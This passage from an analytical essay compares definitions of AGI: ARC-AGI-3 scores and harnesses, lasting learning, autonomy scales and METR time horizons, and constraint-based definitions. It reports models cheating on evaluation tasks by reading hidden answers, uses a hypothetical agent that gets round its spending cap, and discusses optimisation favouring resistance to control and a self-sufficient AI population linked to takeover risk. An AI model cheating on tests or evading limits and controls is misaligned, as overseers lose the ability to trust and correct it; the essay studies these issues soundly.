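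TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9% score came from a model combined with a harness, while OpenAI sells a model. But the 62.7% score also came from such a combination, since the Standard harness supplies memory too. Without a harness, the model would start each move with no information about the previous ones. A definition of AGI based on learning therefore has to state which memory belongs to the learner.

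There is a good case for including memory that works the same way for every task, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists memory among the new abilities that the games would require, so software that supplies memory supplies part of what the foundation wanted to test. This is a reason to use the Standard harness for comparing models, but a weaker reason to deny that the whole system learns.

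The memory software alone doesn't explain Astra's result, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and scored only 38.3%, even though its games were easier. Preserved reasoning also doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between the harnesses. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". If that setting left little private reasoning to preserve, most of the gain must have come from how the adapter handles long histories.

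### Practice on similar puzzles

Under Chollet's definition, a high score indicates less intelligence if the system has practised on similar puzzles. The fast learner in the earlier example had priors of 0.2 and a ratio of 2.0. If practice on thousands of similar puzzles raised its priors to 0.8, and difficulty and experience stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.7, even if the system solved the test puzzles as well as before.

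Keeping the test puzzles private doesn't prevent this. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on purpose or by accident.

The ARC Prize Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or explaining which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning nevertheless included the correct ARC colours for 3 (green) and 6 (magenta). This strongly suggests that its training data included ARC material, but doesn't show how much that material helped.

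Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning also tested the model on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. This is only one test, but private games are the right way to check whether a gain carries over to games that developers couldn't have prepared for.

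A system with almost no generality can also do well on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It was trained from scratch on ARC data alone and can't hold a conversation or add up a bill. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, and training and answering together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved about 17%.

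### Learning that lasts

In the Standard harness, Astra's notes last for only one game, so the official tests don't show whether playing many games makes the system better at the next one. Yet ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Those skills include surgery, which takes people years to learn and requires them to remember what they learned from earlier operations.

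Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning, which leaves a model's weights fixed, is enough to meet a definition of AGI that requires learning. The alternative is continual learning, in which experience produces lasting improvements. Its supporters usually expect these improvements to involve changes to the weights.

The research firm Forrester counts in-context learning toward AGI. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that Forrester analysts Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri call Astra an early form of AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools. They concede that the learning they observed lasted only one session. The article also reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cares more about whether a system learns and adapts than about its architecture. On that view, it shouldn't matter whether a new skill is stored in weights or in text.

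Astra's tool-building is the best evidence for this position. ARC Prize also tested the model in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and for moving guards. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened. Chollet distinguishes a learner from the skill program it produces. Astra and its programs closely fit that distinction, and Astra wrote them without any change to its weights.

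Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, and don't accept a very long prompt as a substitute for long-term memory. There are practical reasons to agree. A model has to reread its notes every time it uses them, and summaries lose detail. If each summary kept 90% of the useful details in the previous one, about 12% would remain after twenty summaries. Some skills are also hard to write down. Reading a radiologist's notes on recognising tumours wouldn't make most people good at it.

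Changing a system's weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting learning. A system that uses test-time training can change its weights for one puzzle and then discard the changes. A system that keeps notes in a file can retain them for years while its weights stay fixed. Training a network on new material may also overwrite what it learned before. If a definition requires lasting learning, tests should therefore measure what the system retains, wherever it stores it.

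Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, tried a version of this with written notes. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* describes an agent based on GPT-5.6 that wrote manuals on what it had learned and won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. Agno then gave the manuals to an agent based on a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Agent | Score | Output tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
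| GPT-5.6 with earlier experience | 100.00 | 80,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash without manuals | 37.33 | 195,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with GPT-5.6's manuals | 96.42 | 65,000 |

The manuals helped the smaller model a great deal, so one system can pass on what it learned to another through written notes. But both models played the same 25 games, so the manuals could have passed on solutions as well as methods. Agno also has a commercial interest in the result. A stronger experiment would use manuals written from some games, test the agent on others, and later retest it on the first games to see what it had retained.

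If the fixed-weights agent from the earlier test cases kept such a file between jobs and got better at its work over a year, it would meet a requirement for lasting learning that it fails without the file. The engineers would have to show that the agent kept improving as the file grew.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize had already made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI. The games have definite goals and consistent rules, unlike most work outside a game. Knoop, quoted by TNW, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

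The ARC Prize Foundation thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with only the Standard harness. Astra's 62.7% falls short of that. So the evidence is incomplete by the foundation's own standard, even leaving aside the world outside the games.

The foundation can replace a test that a model has passed without changing its definition of AGI. Failing a test can show that a system lacks an ability people have, but passing a finite set of games can't show that it could acquire every human skill. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the gap between AI and AGI as a moving target. A critic who complains that the foundation replaces its test whenever a model passes it would have a stronger case against ARC Prize's plans for the next tests, which may cover recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Most people have never done anything like recursive self-improvement, so failing at it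 would be weak evidence that a system falls short of human learning.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agrees that success on these tests isn't proof of AGI. He is impressed that Astra builds explicit models of unfamiliar games, an approach he has urged for years, but thinks the key question is how reliably it can do this elsewhere. He expects it to do best where answers are easy to check and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

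## Definitions by autonomy

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 takes a person a few minutes and has a fixed end. Most jobs last much longer, and the worker often has to decide when the work is finished. The best-known autonomy definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, April 2018).

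### The charter's three conditions

The definition requires autonomy, better-than-human performance and economic value, and a system can meet any two of these conditions without the third. A program that drafted better contracts than any lawyer but needed someone to approve every paragraph would not be highly autonomous. A program that did most paid work by itself, but slightly worse than people, would not outperform them. A program that beat everyone at chess, crosswords and quizzes without help would do very little of economic value.

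"Outperform" is stricter than "match". Morris and colleagues think OpenAI's threshold best fits their Exceptional level (the 99th percentile), two levels above Competent. The charter doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform.

"Most" is also ambiguous, because work can be measured by the number of workers or by their pay. Suppose 60 out of 100 workers earn $30,000 a year and the other 40 earn $90,000. A machine that outperforms only the first group is better at 60% of the work measured by workers, but only a third of it measured by pay.

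Definitions based on economic value leave out some of what people mean by intelligence. Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples, though they concede that the economy may reward these indirectly, through book sales or a manager's success. The price of a task also changes when machines take it over. People once earned a living doing arithmetic for observatories and insurers, but hardly anyone would pay a person for it now. If every task lost its economic value soon after machines mastered it, a system could keep improving without ever outperforming humans at most of the work that was still valuable. Judging systems against a fixed list of jobs, such as those of 2018, would avoid this problem.

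Morris and colleagues also object that a system has to be in use to produce economic value, and that laws or ethical concerns might keep a capable system out of work. The charter's wording doesn't have to mean that the system is in use, since a surgeon on holiday still outperforms most people at surgery. Two other criteria do require use. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test that gives an AI system $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Suleyman's test measures long, independent work directly, but Morris and colleagues consider it narrower than OpenAI's definition and warn that a system whose only target is profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

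People who use OpenAI's definition can still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. Around the end of 2025, the writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did. Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, noting that Opus 4.5 could not yet run a profitable vending machine. One failure doesn't show that a system falls short at most work, but the vending machine represents a large class of jobs in which small decisions add up over weeks. Cotra thought AI agents were less successful at such work partly because they learn poorly on the job and have inflexible long-term memory.

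OpenAI has not always repeated the definition when it states its mission. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but he doesn't define AGI. He mentions autonomy only as something OpenAI wants to give its users.

### Three senses of autonomy

The charter doesn't explain "highly autonomous", which could mean any of the following:

- Working unsupervised: an accounting agent closes a company's books for the year without anyone checking its steps.
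- Choosing one's own goals: a research system decides to study malaria, although nobody asked it to.
- Maintaining oneself: a machine finds its own electricity and replaces its own worn parts.

Autonomy can mean working without supervision, choosing one's own goals or maintaining oneself, and a system can have one of these without the others. A driverless taxi works unsupervised, but the passenger chooses the destination and a mechanic changes the tyres. A dandelion maintains itself but doesn't perform tasks for anyone.

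Definitions of AI agents differ in the same way. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes a 1999 definition in which agents act autonomously to meet their "design objectives", and a 1997 one in which an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". This describes unsupervised work. The charter is most naturally read the same way, since customers mostly pay for work they have asked for.

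Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use the philosophical sense of autonomy, the ability to decide one's own goals. They adopt a three-level scale from 1990. A system at the lowest level achieves objectives that people set, one at the middle level also adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the top level develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at the top level and has no responsible human oversight, and they oppose building such systems. They don't require full autonomy for AGI, which they describe as handling multiple tasks at around the average human level. They mention self-improvement without human help only in their description of superintelligence.

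Requiring AGI to choose its own goals would be odd, because most employees have general intelligence and pursue goals that someone else has set. Unsupervised work does often involve choosing intermediate goals, even though the employer chooses the final one. For example, an agent told to "increase sales" has to decide whether to cut prices, advertise or open another shop.

Adewumi and colleagues accept that genes and surroundings shape even human goals, so they treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Reaching the top level of their scale also indicates little about ability. A program that picked a new target at random every hour would be setting its own objectives but might never achieve any of them.

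### Survival without people

Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI and proposes a different milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. This means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could make copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She notes that Vitalik Buterin had proposed a similar working definition of AGI.

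At first the systems might make more copies by using less computing power for each one. Eventually those savings would run out, and they would have to expand their hardware. They would need to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers and chips, and build data centres and power supplies, while repairing what they already had. They might also have to prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks such a population might exist by about 2031 and is more likely than not to exist by about 2036.

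Her milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI systems can do. AI systems might be able to run a power grid through robots, but if human crews still did the work, there might be too few robots to replace them when they died. She considers this dependence an advantage in a forecast. She expects companies to automate their own operations within a couple of years of being able to, so anyone who rejects the forecast because they doubt this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

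Self-sufficiency would be a very demanding definition of AGI in some ways and an irrelevant one in others. A system could outperform people at every desk job and still fail because it couldn't operate a quartz mine. No single person could pass either, since nobody can make clothes, medicine and electricity alone. The milestone suits Cotra's purpose better because it is directly relevant to the risk of AI systems killing everyone. Systems that did so before they were self-sufficient would also bring about their own end.

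Bruiger (2021) connects self-maintenance to intelligence more closely in a self-published philosophical paper, *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* He argues that because an organism depends on its environment to stay alive, events matter to it and it acts for purposes of its own. A machine without such needs serves only the purposes of the people who made or use it, so Bruiger regards it as a tool whose intelligence is really theirs. He concludes that an AI system with real autonomy and general ability would effectively have to be an artificial organism.

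The argument explains how animals came to have purposes, but it doesn't show that machines could acquire them only in the same way. Autonomy in the sense of unsupervised work doesn't require purposes. An automatic lighthouse can run for years without a keeper, and we needn't assume it has any. Bruiger doubts that artificial organisms are feasible or desirable, partly because their goals might conflict with those of their makers. A company might want to sell the kind of system OpenAI defines but have good reason not to build the kind Bruiger defines.

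*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) makes self-improvement part of the definition. It is modelled on a scale that ranks civilisations by their energy use. The lowest level, for fixed automation such as a scripted office workflow, requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on its scripts. The next level, for agents based on language models, requires only 0.5 on bounded tasks. The lower threshold is reasonable because these agents do harder work and need more help than a payroll script, but it means that a high autonomy score alone is weak evidence of intelligence. To reach the third level, a system must improve for at least seven days in a row in at least one domain.

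Full AGI, as *The Geometry of Benchmarks* describes it, requires sustained autonomous self-improvement across diverse tests. The rate of improvement is

κ = dF/dt

where F is the system's capability on a set of tests and t is time. If F is simply a test score with a maximum of 1, a system with a perfect score has κ = 0 and no longer improves, so it would stop being AGI just when it had mastered the tests. Chojecki allows F to include penalties for using resources, so the system could continue to improve by becoming cheaper to run, but only up to a point.

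### Separate scales for autonomy and capability

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on its own scale. The last column of the table shows the kind of system they think would probably make each arrangement work well.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability probably needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | the person does everything | sketching with a pencil | none |
| 1: Tool | the person controls the task and automates routine parts | checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
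| 2: Consultant | the AI does substantial work when asked | summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | both coordinate the work as equals | training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | the AI leads and the person guides it or does parts of the task | making scientific discoveries | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | the AI is fully autonomous | a personal assistant that acts alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

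"Levels of AGI" argues that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still decide which level to use. For example, a learner driver may need a car with no automation even after fully self-driving cars are widely available. Competent AGI is probably enough for level 3 autonomy, so on this account a system can be AGI without being ready to work alone. OpenAI's charter would not count such a system as AGI if "highly autonomous" means level 5.

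In Morris and colleagues' account, a fully autonomous system also recognises when to consult a person, just as a good employee who works alone still asks before making a major decision. This ability can reduce the need for supervision, because nobody has to watch for those moments.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat autonomy and generality as separate dimensions. They adapt their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. A system at A.0 can act only as a person dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task, at A.2 it automates several while a person stays ready to take over, and at A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs a person for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

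Generality has five levels above zero:

- G.1: one task, such as a single game;
- G.2: a group of closely related tasks, such as board games;
- G.3: several domains that use different cognitive abilities;
- G.4: most domains of human cognitive work;
- G.5: every human cognitive task in every domain.

They rate four systems on both scales:

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | G.1 |
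| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | G.2 |

The Waymo car is more autonomous than either language model but less general, so a system's rating on one scale doesn't determine its rating on the other. Some ratings are debatable. AlphaGo chose all its moves without help, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it only A.3 because people had to start and end its games and handle technical problems. A self-driving car also needs people to maintain it, so graders need a rule for which kinds of help count.

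Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the ability to generate goals on a third scale, "goal complexity", where it appears only at the top level. This distinguishes a system that can work alone from one that chooses its own goals. They also argue that A.5 is not a desirable aim, because the people responsible for the system lose control of it. They make an exception only if the system's effects are contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned with what people want. If a definition of AGI required A.5, they would therefore generally advise against building AGI.

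### Measuring unsupervised work in hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete without help. Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure, the time horizon, in 2025. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, so that METR knows how long each one takes. AI models then attempt the same tasks. They usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. One can write a curve of this kind as

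P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- t is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.
- b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the 80% horizon is 2 hours, because 1 / (1 + 2/8) = 0.8. If b is 0.5, the success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is half an hour. An employer could therefore rely much more on one model than on another with the same 50% horizon.

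The hours are the time a human would need for the task. A model with an 8-hour horizon might finish an 8-hour task in twenty minutes, and it can't necessarily run for 8 hours without going wrong. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite this kind of measurement as a way to gauge goal complexity, not autonomy. It is relevant to both, because longer tasks tend to require longer plans and nobody corrects the model as it works.

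In June 2026, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A model cheats when it passes a task by a forbidden method, such as reading a hidden answer.

A small example shows how scoring can make such a difference. Suppose a model attempts an 8-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. If the curve had to fit only this task, the 50% horizon would be:

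| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Horizon if b = 1 | Horizon if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 out of 10 | 3.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 3 out of 6 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 out of 10 | 19 hours | 44 hours |

With the flatter curve, the highest result is about 30 times the lowest, even though the model did the same thing each time. A real estimate uses many tasks, but the same problem arises if a model often cheats on the longer tasks.

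Which of these treatments is right depends on the purpose. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work properly, which an employer needs to know before leaving it unsupervised. But this may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that finds a shortcut might also have been able to solve the problem. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have succeeded in them as often as in the other runs, but it may cheat mainly on tasks that are too hard for it. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, though the result still gives some indication of how well it can get round a test. An autonomy definition based on time horizons therefore has to specify how to score cheating as well as the number of hours.

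### Autonomy as a choice in deployment

All autonomy definitions face the objection that the people who deploy a system decide how much it does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. In its five levels, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

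They illustrate the levels with one agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same. A user asks it to help explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports on request. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan drafted by the agent, and the two divide the work. As a consultant, the user gives guidance when asked, while the agent plans and does the research. The user can pause the agent or request changes but may have no way to take over directly.

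If "highly autonomous" describes how a system is deployed, a company could stop its system from counting as AGI by adding an approval button, even though the button wouldn't make the system less intelligent. Feng and colleagues also point out that a very limited agent can be highly autonomous, such as one that does calculations in the background all day with access only to a calculator.

A stronger version of the objection is that general ability may not require an autonomous agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each provide a service, such as translation or engineering design. Together they could eventually do any task people wanted. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and people would set concrete goals for the work.

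Drexler's collection of services resembles the router, but some of its services develop new ones, so it could build a program for a task that no existing service covers. He equates general intelligence with this general ability to develop capabilities, which no single agent needs to have.

The charter might allow for this, since it refers to "systems" in the plural. Whether the collection is highly autonomous depends on how much the people contribute. If they plan every project and combine the results themselves, the collection depends on human direction. If one service plans the work, others do it, and another checks it, the collection can work unsupervised even though no single part resembles an independent worker. Drexler's proposal therefore shows that general ability doesn't require one autonomous agent, but it doesn't show that a collection unable to work unsupervised could do everything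 people can do.

Drexler expects people to remain involved because asking them for advice will often be cheap and effective. He also argues that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. But Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own activities because automation will be faster and cheaper. Both views can hold for a while if companies automate the work but people still decide what to make. To be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, AI systems would still have to be able to make those decisions after the people were gone.

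Supporters of autonomy definitions can reply that long unsupervised work is itself a capability. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines autonomy as the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments "without necessary human supervision or correction". The objection about the approval button doesn't apply to this definition, because "necessary" makes autonomy depend on whether the system needs approval, even if its owner insists on giving it. Removing the button from a system that needs approval won't make it autonomous, since more of its mistakes will go uncorrected.

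Working without supervision becomes harder as jobs get longer. Suppose a job has 500 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The system will succeed less than 1% of the time. If it can notice and repair nine out of ten of its own mistakes, the success rate rises to about 61%. The system is then doing checks that it would otherwise need a supervisor to do.

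On this reading, the narrow controller is highly autonomous because it has always kept its reactor within bounds without help, but it lacks general ability. The fixed-weights agent might work alone for an afternoon but need help on a project lasting months, unless it kept good notes. The quick learner would need a teacher on its first day only if it couldn't find practice material by itself.

How much supervision is "necessary" also depends on the consequences of failure. One error in a thousand decisions might be acceptable in a newsletter but not in insulin doses. The limit-breaker is harder to judge because it can finish its work without help, but gets round a spending cap to do so. It is highly autonomous if supervision is necessary only when the work would otherwise fail, but it needs constant supervision if it must also be kept within the cap.

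## Definitions by constraints preserved under optimisation

The limit-breaker can count as AGI under an autonomy definition because it gets round its spending cap without help, but a constraint definition excludes it if the cap is one of the constraints that must still hold as the system optimises or changes itself.

Few definitions of AGI are based on constraints preserved under optimisation. Most of these appear in preprints and blogs, and they have seldom been adopted and hardly been tested. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the ARC Prize Foundation all define AGI without such constraints. Majumdar's definition includes adherence to constraints, but only as one of nine axioms.

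### The common form

The proposals use different vocabularies, and some are much more precise than others. What they share can be reconstructed as one condition:

P(c fails | τ, n) ≤ d, for every c in C and every τ in T, as n rises

- C is the set of constraints.
- T is the set of allowed regime shifts, meaning changes in the tasks, tools, environment or standards of evaluation that the system faces.
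- n is the optimisation pressure, or how hard the system searches for high-scoring options. It could be the number of plans the system compares.
- d is the tolerance, the highest acceptable probability of failure.

For the trading program that must never borrow more than a million dollars, T might include a market crash and a new trading tool. If d is 1%, the program may exceed its limit in at most one run in a hundred under either change, even as it compares more possible trades.

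A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty, but not a constraint. Suppose the builders subtract $5 million from the program's score whenever it exceeds the limit. The program will then exceed the limit for any trade that gains more than $5 million, and a wider search is more likely to find such a trade.

The tolerance applies to each constraint separately, so a system with 20 constraints and a tolerance of 1% could break at least one of them in up to 20% of runs. As noted earlier, 300 runs are enough to check for a failure rate of 1%, so testing 20 regime shifts at five levels of pressure each would take 30,000 runs, although each run could check all the constraints at once.

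The condition doesn't require general ability. The narrow controller satisfies it for the temperature and pressure of its reactor, and a brick satisfies it if every constraint is a prohibition. A full definition of AGI must therefore also require breadth or learning.

### Ashby's essential variables

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby defined adaptation in a similar way in *Design for a Brain* (1952). An animal has "essential variables", such as body temperature and blood sugar, which must stay within certain limits for it to survive. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits. Shivering in the cold and sweating in the heat are opposite responses, but both are adaptive because they keep body temperature within its limits.

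Ashby had already built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate the idea. It had four connected units, each with a pointer that was supposed to stay near the middle. When a disturbance pushed a pointer too far, a switch kept changing that unit's electrical settings at random until the pointers settled.

The homeostat finds better settings only after a variable has left its limits. That is acceptable for a pointer, and perhaps for a spending cap if someone can return the money, but not for the maximum dose of a dangerous drug. When the tolerance for violations is close to zero, a system has to predict them rather than learn from them after they happen.

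Ashby's law of requisite variety, from 1956, is that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it meets. A thermostat that can only turn on a heater can't keep a room below 25 degrees in summer. Keeping essential variables within limits through many kinds of regime shift would therefore take many kinds of ability.

This argument works less well for prohibitions, because a system can satisfy many of them by doing nothing. A trading program that is forbidden to borrow complies even when it is switched off, whereas an animal has to act to avoid starving. Satisfying a constraint that requires action is therefore better evidence of intelligence than satisfying one that only forbids it.

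### Why optimisation pressure matters

Suppose a planner generates plans at random and chooses the one with the highest score. One plan in 10,000 breaks a rule without anyone detecting it, and these plans always score best, perhaps because they save money by skipping a safety check. The planner breaks the rule whenever at least one such plan is among those it compares. For n plans, the probability is

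1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a plan that breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% |

The proportion of rule-breaking plans is the same in every row. With a tolerance of 1%, the planner passes when it compares 100 plans and fails when it compares 1,000, so testing it with a small search could be misleading about how it behaves with a large one.

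The result depends on these plans having the best scores. If they scored no better than other plans, the chance of choosing one would stay at 1 in 10,000 however many plans the planner compared. A checker that caught 99% of the rule-breaking plans would leave only about one undetected in every million plans, so the planner could compare a hundred times as many plans at the same risk. But the risk would still rise as it compared more plans.

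If n has no upper limit, the planner can qualify only if it has no undetected violations. This requirement might exclude almost every real system, so a usable definition has to state the highest pressure at which the constraints must hold. But if that pressure is very low, a system could qualify because it hardly searches.

The planner illustrates Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". The score is a reasonable guide to how good a typical plan is, but a bad guide to how good the highest-scoring one is.

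Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that this problem threatens any general-purpose AI system that developers optimise hard enough. They argue that such a system won't do exactly what its developers intend, because developers can't translate everything they want into a formal objective, and training doesn't produce a model that perfectly satisfies even the objective they write down. The model may be unable to represent the best solution, its data are limited, and training stops before finding the best solution it can represent. For example, a vision model may learn to associate insects with foliage and then fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background.

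A gap between the objective and the intention doesn't always lead to disaster. If every plan's score is within one point of its true value, the highest-scoring plan is at most two points worse than the best one, however many plans the system compares. The danger comes from rare plans whose scores are badly wrong. Maier and colleagues think it plausible that, under strong optimisation, higher scores go with worse results for the developer by default. Their case for caution is stronger than their case for this default, because nobody can check every plan and they argue that developers can't tell in advance at what point this would begin.

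They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They also expect optimisation to favour resistance to control, since controls rule out some high-scoring actions. If they are right, constraints that restrict a system are especially likely to fail as optimisation pressure rises, which is the situation a constraint definition is meant to cover.

### Osmani's structural model

The most detailed constraint definition is mathematical. *SMGI* ("Structural Model of General Intelligence"), a March 2026 preprint by Osmani, defines AGI without referring to human ability, benchmark scores or model size. The structural model has six parts, illustrated here with an imaginary email assistant.

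| Part | What it contains | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Representation (r) | the form into which the system puts its raw input | sender, subject and date |
| Hypotheses (H) | the predictors, policies or programs it can use | possible ways to sort and answer messages |
| Prior (Π) | what it favours before it sees the data | a preference for simple rules |
| Evaluators (L) | the standards it uses to score results | speed, politeness and privacy |
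| Environments (E) | the situations and tasks it may face | different offices' inboxes |
| Memory (M) | what it stores, with rules for writing and forgetting | what each correspondent prefers |

Most theories of learning hold several of these parts fixed and study how a system finds a good hypothesis. Osmani lets the other parts change too. The assistant might get access to a calendar, move to a law firm or start giving privacy more weight. The definition applies to the six parts together with the way the system changes over time, and it imposes four obligations:

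- Closure: there is a set of acceptable states, S*, and an allowed change never takes the system out of it.
- Stability: some measure V of the system's state satisfies E[V(sₜ)] ≤ B × V(s₀) + B at every time t. Here s₀ is the starting state, sₜ is the state at time t, E is the average over chance, and B is a fixed number.
- Capacity: the complexity of the hypotheses available in S* has a finite upper limit. This helps keep good results on past data relevant to new data.
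- Evaluative invariance: a protected part of the evaluator stays the same.

Osmani includes evaluators because of David Hume's argument that facts alone don't determine what anyone ought to do. The assistant could predict exactly how every recipient would react to a message and still have no standard for choosing which message to send. This is a good reason to state the standard, but it doesn't by itself show that a system whose standards change lacks general intelligence.

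### How the evaluator changes

The evaluator can change, but only within limits. At the start, someone specifies a set of invariants, written Φ. Osmani gives hard safety constraints, logical consistency and core moral commitments as examples. When the system learns something that suggests a new evaluator, it adopts the nearest admissible one:

new evaluator = the ℓ in K that minimises D(ℓ, proposed evaluator)

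K is the set of evaluators that satisfy the invariants in an audit, and D measures the difference between two evaluators. Suppose the email assistant's evaluator is a weighted average of speed and privacy. In the audit, the assistant keeps leaks below an agreed limit if privacy has a weight of at least 0.4. If users keep rewarding fast replies and the system proposes a privacy weight of 0.25, the rule changes it to 0.4. The rule would leave a proposed weight of 0.6 unchanged.

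This rule lets the assistant learn without letting its users gradually train away its privacy standard. But whenever the rule corrects a proposal in this example, it chooses the lowest weight that passes the audit. If the audit is slightly wrong and the safe minimum is really 0.45, the corrected evaluator will be unsafe. Setting a higher minimum, such as 0.5, would leave a margin for error.

The audit covers only a chosen set of cases, so passing it doesn't guarantee that the invariants hold everywhere. As the planner example shows, a system that searches many evaluators for one that passes the audit and scores well may find one that exploits a gap in the audit.

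Osmani also requires that the system not satisfy a constraint by erasing the information needed to enforce it. For example, if a correspondent asks the assistant to keep a letter confidential, the assistant must not delete the request and then forward the letter.

The idea of revising standards in this way comes partly from the philosopher John Rawls. In his "reflective equilibrium", people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases to fit each other. Fixing Φ at the start is stricter, since it protects some principles from revision in response to later judgments. Osmani, however, allows certified changes to protected norms in the informal statement of the four obligations, and discusses evolving norms in the conclusion. Because a system could otherwise satisfy its constraints by rewriting them, a definition would have to specify who may approve such changes.

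### What Osmani proves and what the theory assumes

Osmani argues that all four obligations are necessary by describing, for each one, a system that fails it but meets the other three. This doesn't work for stability, because the definition requires only that some measure V satisfies the formula, and V = 0 for every state always does. Osmani uses V = 0 elsewhere in the same proof. The example of an unstable system is a counter that increases by one forever. If V is the count, V grows without limit, but if V is zero, the counter meets the stability obligation, as does every other system.

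Closure has a similar weakness, because S* could include every state the system can be in, and the system could then never leave it. To repair both obligations, someone could choose S* and V before the test and require V to measure something important, such as how far the assistant's memory has drifted from its records. Osmani asks for explicit, checkable evidence of this general kind. But the result would depend heavily on the choice of S* and V, much as Majumdar's definition depends on the choice of tasks.

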